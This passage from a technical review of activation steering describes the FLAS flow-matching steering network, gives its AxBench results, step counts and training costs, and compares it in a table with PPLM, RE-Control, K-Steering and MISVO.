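The other way to cut the cost is to train a network to produce the direction, as Madotto and colleagues did with adapters and Yang and colleagues did with PiLM's controller. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, take this further with FLAS. Their network v takes the current hidden state h, a time t and a written description c of the wanted concept, and outputs a velocity. The program follows it in N steps:

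h ← h + (T/N)·v(h, t, c)

A larger T means stronger steering. If v were the same for every h and t, steering would amount to adding a fixed vector with strength T. Because the program recomputes v after each step, the path can bend, much as PPLM's path does when PPLM recomputes the gradient.

Jin and colleagues trained FLAS's v directly on example answers that contain the wanted concept, with the ordinary next-token objective, whereas the earlier imitators learned to copy the updates of a slow method. They varied T at random during training so that v would work at different strengths. The concept is part of the input, so a user can describe a new one without training anything.

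On AxBench concepts absent from its training, FLAS scored 1.015 out of 2 with Gemma-2-2B, while prompting scored 0.762. With Gemma-2-9B, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting 1.091, a difference too small to mean much. On concepts from its training set, FLAS scored 1.025 with the 2B model and 1.185 with the 9B model, well above the best trained vectors that Bao and colleagues tested, which scored 0.803 and 0.905.

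On the smaller model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two, 1.015 with three and 1.020 with ten, so three steps were enough. This is some evidence that the direction has to change along the way, at least for this network. Even the one-step version depends on the hidden state, so the experiment tests the effect of bending the path for a given token, not of adapting to the text in general.

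FLAS also worked better at high strengths. Jin and colleagues trained it with values of T up to 2, and it still worked at 4. With three simpler methods, including difference vectors, the model lost fluency and stopped following instructions as the strength increased. The FLAS network has presumably learned to steer without leaving the region where the model writes well, because its training penalised bad text directly.

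FLAS needs a large training run. It outperformed prompting only once its training set reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, and the main results used 16,000. Its network has 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger one. Running the network for three steps adds about 10% to the computation for each token. A comparable method for shortening the reasoning of large models took less than a day on one Nvidia A100 to train its network for QwQ-32B, according to *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026).

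### The methods side by side

The table compares these methods with PPLM. The running times come from different models and machines, so they are given as multiples of the time unsteered generation takes. The values in the last column for K-Steering and FLAS are estimates based on the sizes of the networks.

| Method | What the program differentiates | Where it makes the change | How often | Cost |
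|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | The attribute model and the language model | Cached keys and values in all layers | 3 to 10 updates per token | 44 to 52 times the unsteered time, with a discriminator and ten updates |
| RE-Control | A value network of two or three layers | Last hidden state | 30 to 200 updates per token | 1.4 to 2.9 times the unsteered time, in batches |
| K-Steering | A classifier with two hidden layers | Hidden states in one layer or in all | Usually one update per pass, at most ten | About 0.05 percent more arithmetic per update in one layer |
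| MISVO | The output matrix W | Last hidden state, with one vector per position | 16 or 32 updates per prompt | 256 or 1,024 complete answers per prompt, plus the updates |
| FLAS | Nothing while the model writes | Hidden states in one layer | Three steps per token | About 10 percent more arithmetic per token |
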